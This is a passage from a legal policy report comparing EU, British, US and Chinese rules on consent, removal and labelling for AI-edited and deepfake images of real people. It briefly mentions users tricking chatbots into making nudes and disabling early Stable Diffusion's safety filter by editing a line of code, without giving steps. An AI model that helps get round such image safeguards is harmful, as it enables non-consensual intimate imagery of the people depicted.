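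Deployers covered by the ban violate it only if they act on purpose. A photographer whose editing software unexpectedly produces a nude is not liable, nor is an advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a poorly safeguarded tool. But a deployer who tricks a well-protected chatbot into making a nude is liable.

### Open models and uncertain identities

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited practices. However, the ban applies to AI "systems", and a file of weights without a program to run it is a model rather than a system.

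For this reason, Alexandersson doubts that publishing weights is enough to violate the ban, but regards a developer who adapts an open model to undress people and shares the adaptation as the provider of a prohibited system. The adaptation's purpose would be clear, but the developer could reply that the file does nothing until someone combines it with a base model and other software. *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of politicians by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), calls for the EU's rules to cover misuse of open-weight models.

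The legislators addressed the worry about open models with a compromise in Recital 12. Developers may build systems with the technical ability to generate such images, and a released system is judged by what users can do without significant technical modification. If people find a way round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the system, for example as open source. Much will depend on what "significant" means. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, could disable its safety filter by changing a line or two of code, which hardly seems significant. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photos seems more likely to count. In either case, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

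Shultz and colleagues identify another gap in the law, involving what they call gateway sites. These sites put a link to a nudifier next to a named person's biography or portrait. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 members on such pages. A ban on providing and using AI systems may not cover gateway operators, because they did not make the nudifier and may not have used it.

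Others fear that the ban will reach too far. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, supported it on condition that it spared legitimate uses. Alexandersson expects providers to block lawful pictures rather than risk enormous fines. The legislators describe the ban in recital 14 as "closely tailored" because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual ones and requires only reasonable safeguards from general tools. Those limits would help an artist or a specialist provider in court, but they give the provider of a general chatbot little reason to permit nudes, since it loses almost nothing by refusing them all.

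The amendment does not define "identifiable". Suppose the nude shows no face but does show a tattoo that everyone in the office knows. Strangers could not identify the colleague, but coworkers could. Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. A court would probably borrow that test, and the tattoo would then be enough. The Beijing Internet Court's test of recognisability could lead to the same result.

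A provider's model cannot distinguish a living person's face in an uploaded picture from one made by another image generator. The provider can either refuse intimate edits of every realistic face or accept that it will sometimes misjudge which faces are real.

### What the criminal law adds

The ban probably does not bind private users, so criminal law has to deal with most of the people who make the pictures. The regulation allows criminal law to apply, along with national rights to one's image, privacy and dignity.

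Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets minimum rules that EU member states must put into national law by 14 June 2027. They must make it a crime to produce or alter material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then make it public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause the person serious harm. Threatening to do so to coerce someone must also be a crime. The directive does not require states to punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it private. Its wording also covers fake nudes less clearly than fake sex scenes, because a person shown simply standing naked is not engaged in a sexually explicit activity.

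Member states can go further, and they have done so in different ways. Italy created a broader offence in Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year. Article 612-quater of its Penal Code sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes another person unjust harm by spreading, without consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices that could deceive people into thinking they are genuine. The offence covers fake speeches as well as fake nudes, but because it depends on deception, a user who clearly labels a nude as AI-made may have a defence.

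France has a similar rule for non-sexual montages, which are lawful without the person's consent if they are obviously artificial or labelled as such. Sexual deepfakes fall under a separate offence, and labelling them is no defence. In Germany, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, making a sexualised deepfake was not yet an offence in itself, and the justice ministry was drafting a bill. These differences also affect platforms, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to deal with illegal content but mostly leaves other laws to define what is illegal.

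Denmark's government published a draft in July 2025 that would use copyright law to protect everyone from having realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice published without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government aimed for it to take effect on 31 March 2026, and any enacted text may differ. Of the European measures described here, the draft comes closest to China's portrait right, though it covers publication and not private creation.

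England and Wales acted first against the creation of fake intimate images. Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent has been a specific offence there since January 2024. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. This applies even if the user never shows the image to anyone. The definition of an intimate image is also wider than the EU's because it includes images of people wearing only underwear.

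| Law | Making the picture | Sharing it | Non-sexual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Prohibits it for deployers | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Directive 2024/1385 | No offence required | Offence if public and likely to cause serious harm | Does not apply |
| Italy, Article 612-quater | No offence | Offence if deceptive and harmful | Covers them |
| Denmark, 2025 draft | No consent needed | Consent needed for publication, with exceptions | Covers them |
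| England and Wales | Offence | Offence | Does not apply |

British law is also stricter about removal. Shultz and colleagues note that newly enacted British rules require platforms to take down such images within 48 hours, while no EU law sets a fixed deadline. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act promptly after a notice, which leaves the acceptable delay open to dispute. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also wants certain platforms to detect known intimate images automatically by comparing stored fingerprints, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Once someone had reported the first copy, the depicted person would not have to report each new one.

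### From the film scene to the nude

EU-wide law places few limits on the joke film scene. If the user shows it to a few friends, the GDPR's household exemption applies to the user. The provider can probably rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, and the ban on intimate images does not apply. The colleague may object to the provider's processing, but the provider has usually finished by then.

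Whether the user needs consent to post the film scene publicly depends on the country. German law has required consent for distributing a person's portrait since 1907, with exceptions such as one for pictures of contemporary history. In France, the user would avoid criminal liability if the scene were an obvious joke or clearly labelled, and the Danish draft would protect parody. The Italian offence requires unjust harm, which a flattering picture of the colleague as a film hero is unlikely to cause. English law has no general right to one's own image.

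The fake advertisement is an easier case because the company that publishes it is acting commercially, so no personal exemption applies. The company's interest in a false endorsement will not outweigh the colleague's rights, so in practice it needs the colleague's consent under the GDPR. EU consumer law also prohibits advertising that misleads customers, whether or not the colleague agreed. In England, a celebrity could sue for "passing off", as Rihanna successfully did when Topshop sold T-shirts with her photo on them. That claim requires a commercial reputation, which the colleague presumably lacks, so data protection law would be the better route in England too.

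A provider violates the AI Act if it sells a nudifier without reliable proof of consent, or if it runs a general tool that readily makes nude pictures of real people and lacks adequate safeguards. Whether the user commits an offence depends on where they live and what they do with the picture. A private user who makes the nude and keeps it on a phone commits an offence in England, but commits none under Directive 2024/1385 in a member state that has done only what the directive requires.

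## When does American law require the depicted person's consent?

No general federal law in the United States requires a person's consent before someone edits their face. Federal law applies once somebody publishes an intimate image. Everything else is left to the states, whose consent rules cover different acts, such as using a face to sell something, scanning it, or offering a tool that digitally undresses people. The First Amendment's protection of speech and a 1996 statute that shields websites limit the reach of all these rules.

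### The crime of publishing an intimate image

The main federal statute is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, the act's two main changes to federal law are new crimes of publishing intimate images and new duties for platforms.

A person commits the crime by knowingly using an online service to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. If the image is a fake of an adult, a prosecutor must also prove that:

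- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

For a real image of an adult, the prosecutor must prove an invasion of privacy rather than a lack of consent to publication. This means showing that the publisher knew or should have known that the person could reasonably expect privacy when the image was made.

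Consent is no defence if the person shown is under 18. The prosecutor must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Older and harsher laws on child sexual abuse material apply to the worst of these pictures.

The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud and coercion. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to a partner, does not by itself count as consent to its publication.

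The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic image. The Act does not mention labels, so a defendant could argue that printing "made with AI" across a nude makes it distinguishable. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would defeat the law's purpose.

Publishing an intimate image carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a fake in order to intimidate or extort carries up to 18 months, or up to 30 months if it shows a minor. Courts must also order the offender to compensate the victim.

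The Act does not punish private creation. A user who makes a nude image of a colleague and keeps it on a phone commits no offence under the Act, but would in England. The Act also does not define "publish", so a court may have to decide whether sending the picture to one friend counts as publishing.

### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images on request. The depicted person, or someone they authorise, sends a signed notice that identifies the image, states in good faith that its publication was not consensual, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped or recoloured copy is not identical, so the person may have to report it separately.

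The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user content, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. It does not apply to email or internet access providers. A stand-alone face-editing tool usually falls outside it, because the tool returns a picture to one customer without publishing it. Because the Act addresses the spread of images, it hardly regulates the companies whose models make them.

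The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this half of the Act and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. On the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints from people whose requests a platform has ignored or who found no way to make one. The Act does not give these people a right to sue the platform.

#### Will platforms remove too much?

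Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that these images do harm but object to the removal procedure. A platform can be penalized for ignoring a valid request, but the Act protects it from claims if it wrongly removes a lawful picture in good faith. With two days to decide, a small site will find it safest to delete whatever anyone reports. The person who posted the picture has no statutory right to contest its removal, and the Act sets no specific penalty for a false request. Someone could therefore use false requests to suppress news photos, lawful pornography or a political cartoon. Critics also worry about encrypted chat services, which cannot see what their users send and are not covered by the exclusion for email.

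Supporters reply that intimate images are a narrow category that moderators can usually recognise, and that a slow procedure is useless to someone whose picture is spreading through a school. The law also gives platforms some discretion, because the FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply", and it protects removals only where the facts make the unlawful publication apparent. A platform may therefore reject a request about a fully clothed politician.

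The critics are right about the incentives, and Congress could easily have reduced the problem. American copyright law has let users contest removals since 1998, and a later bill on digital replicas included both a counter-notice and penalties for false claims. A counter-notice that automatically restored a contested nude would be unsuitable here, but a right to human review, with the image kept offline in the meantime, would do victims little harm.

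### The right of publicity

For pictures that are not sexual, the depicted person's main claim is usually the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. This right exists only in state law. Since 1903, New York has required written consent before anyone uses a living person's picture for advertising or trade. California prohibits knowingly using a person's likeness on products or in advertising without consent, and sets minimum damages of $750. Both laws protect ordinary people as well as celebrities. Ohio and Pennsylvania protect a likeness only if it has commercial value, which an office worker's likeness may lack.

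Defendants usually argue that their work is protected expression. California's courts apply a "transformative use" test, which asks whether the artist added enough creative content to make the work more than a likeness of the celebrity. The state's Supreme Court set out the test in 2001 in a case about T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges. The drawing failed the test because it was simply a good portrait. New York treats art and newsworthy material as largely outside its statute. In 2015 one of its appeal courts rejected a claim by a family whom an artist had secretly photographed through the windows of their flat, because the artist exhibited the photos as art.

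In Young v NeoCortext, a court had to apply the Californian test to a face-swap app. NeoCortext makes Reface, which lets users put their own faces onto people in a catalogue of pictures and film clips. Kyland Young, a contestant on the television show Big Brother, found himself in the catalogue and sued in 2023 on behalf of everyone in his position. The free version of the app stamped a watermark on the results, which users had to pay to remove. Young argued that NeoCortext was using his likeness in these free samples to sell subscriptions.

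NeoCortext replied that copyright law displaced the claim, since Young was really complaining about the copying of clips he did not own. It also argued that every swap was transformative because the user's face replaced his. In September 2023 a federal court in California rejected both arguments at that stage and let the case proceed. On transformative use, it noted that only the face changed, and that the rest of Young's body could still appear in the setting that had made him known.

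The court decided only that Young had a plausible claim, and did not rule on whether he should win. In Beijing, the two models' portrait claim failed because nobody could recognise them in the finished template. In California, by contrast, the company's commercial use of the original picture can matter even when the customer's edit removes the person's face.

The NeoCortext case is less helpful to someone whose photo a stranger uploads. NeoCortext chose the catalogue itself and allegedly used it as advertising. A provider that only processes an uploaded portrait, and shows it to nobody else, has a much better argument that it has not used the likeness to sell anything.

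### Illinois and the scan of the face

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the closest American law to a rule requiring consent at upload. A company may not collect a scan of a person's face geometry until it has told that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and has received a written release, which can be signed electronically. The person can sue without proving injury and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation.

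A release signed by the user does not cover a colleague in the photo. On a strict reading, the provider therefore needs the colleague's signature before its software measures their face, even if the edit is a harmless joke.

Courts have not properly tested that reading in the suits against photo-avatar apps. In 2021 a user in Illinois sued Wemagine.AI, the Canadian company behind Voilà AI Artist, an app that turns portraits into cartoons. A federal court dismissed the case in January 2022 because it had no jurisdiction over the company. In 2023 other users sued Prisma Labs over Lensa, whose "magic avatars" feature turned a set of selfies into stylised portraits. A judge sent them to private arbitration, as Lensa's terms of service required. A depicted person who never used the app never accepted such terms, so an arbitration clause should not prevent the colleague from suing in court.

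Zellmer v Meta, decided by a federal appeals court in June 2024, is a bigger obstacle. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook's software had computed a numerical "face signature" from each. The court accepted that the Act can protect people who are not a company's customers. Zellmer still lost, because the signatures could not identify him and so were not biometric identifiers. The provider of a face-swap tool can argue, as it can under the GDPR, that its model does not identify anyone. The decision does not bind Illinois courts, which could read their own statute more broadly.

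Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so a Texan in the colleague's position cannot sue under it.

### State laws aimed at the tool

Some states regulate toolmakers directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a right in their voice and likeness. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised likeness available to the public, even if they aren't selling anything. It also makes companies liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's likenesses or voices without permission. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), the Act also protects music labels that have contracts with recording artists, which reflects its origins in fears in Nashville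 about cloned singers. The rule on tools might cover a dedicated celebrity face-swapper, but the maker of a general photo editor can argue that its product has a different primary function.

California concentrates on the businesses that serve nudifiers. Its law already let people sue anyone who created and intentionally disclosed a sexual deepfake of them without their consent, which must be a signed agreement in plain language. AB 621, in force since January 2026, extends liability to those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist such conduct. A company can also be liable if it keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. Hosting firms and payment processors are easier to find than the nudifiers' operators, and most nudifiers cannot do business without them.

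Since September 2025, Texas has required any company that offers a public tool for making artificial sexual material to ensure that anyone whose face and body are used as a source is an adult and has consented. No federal rule comes as close to requiring verified consent. Texas also punishes people who produce or distribute sexual deepfakes without consent.

In 2025, Minnesota legislators debated a bill that would instead have required companies to disable nudifying functions for users in the state, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Such a rule applies even if nobody publishes the picture or the depicted person never learns of it.

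### How Section 230 and the First Amendment limit these claims

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user makes a fake advertisement with one company's tool and posts it on another company's social network, Section 230 usually protects the network from a claim under state law. It does not protect the user, and it has no effect on federal criminal law.

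The company that made the tool has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230, which does not cover anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. The user supplies a photo and a sentence, but the model generates the colleague's naked body. The provider can argue that its tool is neutral, like a word processor, but a word processor does not add images that the user never supplied. The better view is that a provider helps to create what its model draws, so Section 230 should not protect it. A platform that both generates and displays an image would lose protection for the same reason.

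The statute also exempts intellectual property law, and federal courts disagree about whether that includes state rights of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2007 that the exemption covers only federal intellectual property law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in 2021 that it covers state intellectual property law too. Karen Hepp, a television newsreader, had sued after her photo appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. Someone in her position can therefore bring a publicity claim against the platform in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles.

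The First Amendment limits the laws that legislatures can pass. Courts treat a realistic fake as protected speech unless it belongs to a category such as fraud, defamation or obscenity, and they are suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, giving great weight to privacy. That reasoning does not fully apply to a sexual deepfake, which reveals no private fact because the body is invented. But the harm to dignity and reputation is similar enough that a narrow law against publishing sexual deepfakes should survive.

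A ban on private creation is harder to defend because the Supreme Court held in Stanley v Georgia (1969) that a state cannot punish a person merely for possessing obscene material at home. Legislators can respond that the material in that case did not show fabricated nudity of an identifiable person, and that a stored fake can easily be published. They can also regulate the business that sells the picture, since it cannot claim the privacy of the home.

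### What Congress has not yet passed

Two bills would change much of this. The Senate passed the first, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, on 13 January 2026. It would let people depicted in sexually explicit or nude deepfakes sue in federal court. They could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed the deepfake, produced or possessed it intending to disclose it, or knowingly solicited and received it. The defendant must have known that the depicted person did not consent, or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

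The bill also covers making an image without sharing it, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that the person had not consented and was likely to suffer harm. This would cover the private creation that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out, though with damages instead of prison. The depicted person could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They would have ten years from discovering the image to sue, and a judge could let them use a pseudonym. A label would not help the defendant, because the bill treats a realistic fake as a forgery regardless of any accompanying text.

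It is less clear how the DEFIANCE Act would apply to tool providers. A company whose server automatically generates thousands of pictures could deny that it "knowingly produced" any particular one. That argument could be convincing from the provider of a general chatbot, though hardly from the operator of a nudifier.

Some free-speech advocates support the bill. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, praises it as specific enough to protect victims without encouraging censorship. Unlike the removal duty, the bill lets people sue those who make and spread an image, and it gives platforms no reason to delete lawful posts.

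The House of Representatives has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill had stalled there. Hilton, the businesswoman and television personality, said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. The bill was still at the House desk in early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

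The NO FAKES Act, which is also before the U.S. Congress, would create the first national right in one's own voice and likeness. People could authorise or refuse the public use of their digital replicas, and a licence from a living adult would generally have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. The bill makes exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, among others, but none applies to sexually explicit replicas. An individual who shared an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

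The bill's rule on tools would cover only products that are primarily designed or marketed to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, or that have little other commercial use. A site that clones one famous singer would clearly be covered. An app that works on any face could argue that it targets nobody in particular, and the bill would shield general tools from liability for replicas their users publish. The right also applies only to replicas that reach the public, so the bill would not require consent for a picture that stays on the user's phone.

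By its own terms, the bill would count as an intellectual property law, which would settle the dispute about Section 230 for claims under it. It would override some state claims over replicas in expressive works. Claims that existed on 2 January 2025 would survive, including those under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, as would state statutes of any date on sexually explicit replicas.

According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), this is the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, and the most significant change is a new counter-notice procedure. A user could contest a removal, but only with a signature witnessed by a notary. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the procedure was unworkable and that platforms would remove too much. YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill.

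The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although several senators, including Texas Republican Ted Cruz, still had free speech concerns. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on 30 September Cruz alone blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes. The bill was almost certainly NO FAKES, since the Senate had already passed the DEFIANCE Act.

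#### Could Congress override the states?

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Only Congress or the courts, not the president, can set state laws aside.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override would apply to state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A right of publicity would probably survive it, because such a right regulates what people do with a face, not how anyone builds a model. A state rule that required developers to build safeguards into a model would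 be more vulnerable. Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating a package with the White House that would have combined a limited override with the NO FAKES Act.

None of these plans had become law by early December. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs.

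| Law | What needs consent | Who can be liable | Picture that stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing an intimate image | Publisher; platform that ignores a valid request | Not covered |
| Publicity rights in New York and California | Commercial use of a likeness | Advertiser or seller | Not covered |
| Illinois biometric law | Scanning face geometry | Company that runs the tool | Covered, if the scan counts as biometric |
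| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Making a likeness public | Publisher; maker of a dedicated tool | User not covered |
| Texas laws on sexual deepfakes | Making or distributing the image | User; company offering the tool | Covered |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Making, soliciting or disclosing an intimate fake | Mainly users | Covered if harm is likely |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Making a replica public | Publisher; platform after notice; maker of a dedicated tool | Not covered |

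### One colleague, several states

In most states the user needs no consent for the joke film scene, whether they keep it or post it, because nobody is selling anything and the First Amendment strongly protects humour. The colleague could sue for defamation if the scene implied something false and damaging, but a flattering picture of a film hero does not. Tennessee's statute is wide enough to cover a public post, so a user there would have to rely on its exceptions for satire and other protected speech. In Illinois the user is not liable, but the provider may be, because it scanned the colleague's face without a written release.

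The fake advertisement needs consent in New York and California, and New York requires it in writing. In Ohio or Pennsylvania, the colleague would first have to show that their likeness has commercial value. Federal trademark law also prohibits false endorsements, but it mainly helps people who make money from their fame. If the advertisement appears on a social network, the colleague's chance of holding the network liable depends on which federal court hears the case. People who bought the product have separate claims under laws against deceptive advertising.

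Publishing the nude is a federal crime if it looks authentic and meets the Act's other conditions, and the colleague can have it removed from a covered platform within 48 hours anywhere in the country. If the user never shares it, the outcome again depends on the state. In Texas, making the image may itself be an offence. In California, the colleague can sue the user under the deepfake statute only if the user disclosed the image. The nudifier's operator may be liable in both states, if someone can identify the operator and bring them before an American court.

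## What labels must an edited picture carry in each place?

In China, the provider of a face-editing tool must put a visible label on the picture and a machine-readable mark in its file. In the EU, the provider must mark the file, and a professional user who publishes a deepfake must label it. The United States has no federal labelling law for edited pictures. California requires a hidden mark but no visible label, and New York's newest labelling rule covers only advertisements that feature invented people.

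### China: text in the corner

The Deep Synthesis Provisions introduced China's main labelling duties in January 2023. According to Conventus Law's summary, Article 16 requires providers to add a technical label that does not affect the user's experience, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public, and it lists face generation and face swapping among such services. Neither article specifies how large the visible label must be or what the technical one must contain.

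Regulators filled those gaps with two documents released on 14 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The first, a set of Measures, assigns duties to providers, platforms, app stores and users. The second, the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, prescribes the format of the labels. Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology policy, translated the standard in full in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* and considers such standards almost equivalent to law.

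The standard requires a picture's visible label to be text containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised". A symbol without words, like the ghost on Snapchat's AI images, would not comply. The text must be at an edge or corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, which is 50 pixels for a portrait 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 pixels high.

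A video needs the same text starting on its opening frame and lasting at least two seconds at normal playback speed. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so a clip cut from the middle of a long video may have no visible label even if nobody erased one.

The hidden label is an entry in the file's metadata whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It records:

- whether AI made the picture (1), may have made it (2) or is suspected of having made it (3);
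- the name or code of the provider, and the number that the provider gave the picture;
- the name or code of the platform that distributed the picture, and the platform's own number for it.

Two reserved fields can hold further data, such as a digital signature that lets software detect tampering. The regulators encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them. In August 2025 a Chinese standards committee added a guide to writing the entry into common image formats such as JPEG, PNG and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025).

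#### What platforms and users must do

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's English text, set three rules for labelling uploaded pictures. If the metadata identify a picture as AI-made, the platform must display a notice saying so. If the metadata don't, but the user declares the picture AI-made, the platform must warn viewers that it may be. If neither applies, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must warn viewers that it suspects the picture is AI-made.

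The platform must also write its own name and reference number into the file. To place a picture in either of the first two classes, the platform can read an entry in the file or accept the user's declaration. Placing a picture in the third class depends on how thoroughly the platform checks it, and the Measures do not prescribe a detector or a minimum accuracy.

Article 10 requires users who post AI-made content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. It has no exception for private users, so someone who posts the joke film scene of a colleague on a personal account must declare it too. It also prohibits maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, and supplying tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" gives a defence to a user who accidentally crops out the label while fitting a picture to a profile frame.

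Before listing an app, an app store must ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials.

#### Files without a visible label

Article 9 lets a provider deliver a picture without a visible label if the user requests it that way. The provider's service agreement must first make clear that the user must then label the picture and is responsible for how it is used. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

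A film studio that wants a clean frame could use this exception, but Article 9 does not limit it to professionals or require the provider to ask for a reason. The maker of the fake advertisement could request a clean file too. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata entry must still stay in the file. The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require providers to verify users' identities, so the logs should let the authorities find out who made the request.

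The Measures contain no exception for art or satire. They also set no fines, and Article 13 instead refers regulators to other laws. For example, China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require a platform that discovers unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. A platform that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. This is small for a large platform, but regulators can also order a service to suspend updates.

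### The EU: the provider marks, the deployer labels

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated output so that software can detect it. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission.

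Providers do not have to mark the results of "standard editing", or of edits that do not substantially change the input or its meaning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 interpret standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new or changing its meaning, style or intent. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with the guidelines and the Code of Practice, lists minor cropping, sharpening and removing red eye as exempt. Edits that replace a face, insert a person or alter someone's body shape must be marked, so all three edits of the colleague's photo need a mark.

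Orrick's summary gives face blurring as an example of both exempt standard editing and substantial alteration. The provider of a blurring tool can probably still skip the mark, because the Act joins the two exceptions with "or", so one is enough.

#### Which pictures need a visible label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required deployers to disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026. It does not bind private users, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A company that makes the picture on somebody else's website is still covered, because under the guidelines a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for using the system, even without technical control over it.

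Under the Act's definition, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles real people, things, places, organisations or events, and that someone would wrongly take for genuine. This is wider than the everyday meaning, since a realistic fake of a famous bridge on fire counts even if nobody is on the bridge. Under the guidelines, the deployer has to consider the full variety of the likely audience, including children, elderly people and those with little experience of digital media, rather than what an average viewer would believe. An edit can therefore need a label even if any graphic designer would recognise it as fake.

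Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure by the time they first see the picture, without opening a menu or using a detector. In a social media feed, that means when they scroll to it. A notice in the terms and conditions, or only in a film's end credits, does not comply.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, deployers must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A cinema, for example, could put the notice at the entrance. The Commission interprets this exception strictly, and ambiguous content does not qualify. A comedy programme that shows the colleague as a film hero could use the exception. An advertiser who calls a fake endorsement "creative" probably could not, because customers are meant to take the endorsement seriously.

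#### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code on these marking and labelling duties on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The code has one section for providers and one for deployers, and a company can sign whichever applies to it.

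A provider that signs agrees to put at least two layers of marking in pictures that people will share online: metadata with a digital signature and a time stamp, and an invisible watermark. A stored fingerprint is optional. The provider must also offer a detector, usually free, that shows users in plain terms which kind of mark it found. Signatories should have a way to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, someone who finds a suspicious picture may have to try one provider's detector after another.

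The guidelines allow a single marking technique if it meets all four of the Act's quality requirements, while the Code requires two under the current state of the art. The Commission maintains that the Code imposes nothing beyond the Act. These positions can be consistent, because a provider that doesn't sign the Code may use one technique if it can show that the technique meets the Act's requirements. That would be difficult with metadata alone, because anyone can delete it.

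Deployers that sign agree to use a common EU icon or an equivalent label. One version of the icon has only the letters "AI", and two others add the word "generated" or "modified". A real photo with a new face would take the "modified" version. According to Orrick, the versions with words did significantly better for clarity in user tests in several member states. For a video, the label must appear at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals, so a viewer who joins late should still see it. Under the Chinese standard, that viewer could miss the label.

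Using the icon is optional even for signatories, and neither the icon nor a signature proves that a company has complied with the Act. The benefit of signing is mainly procedural. The Commission says that, for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. The Commission's page explains how to sign but lists no signatories, so it is unclear how widely companies have adopted the Code.

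A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company's size determines which limit applies, as with the ban on intimate images. A platform that only hosts the picture has no labelling duty under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but unlike the Chinese Measures, it doesn't require them for every upload.

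### California: a mark that viewers cannot see

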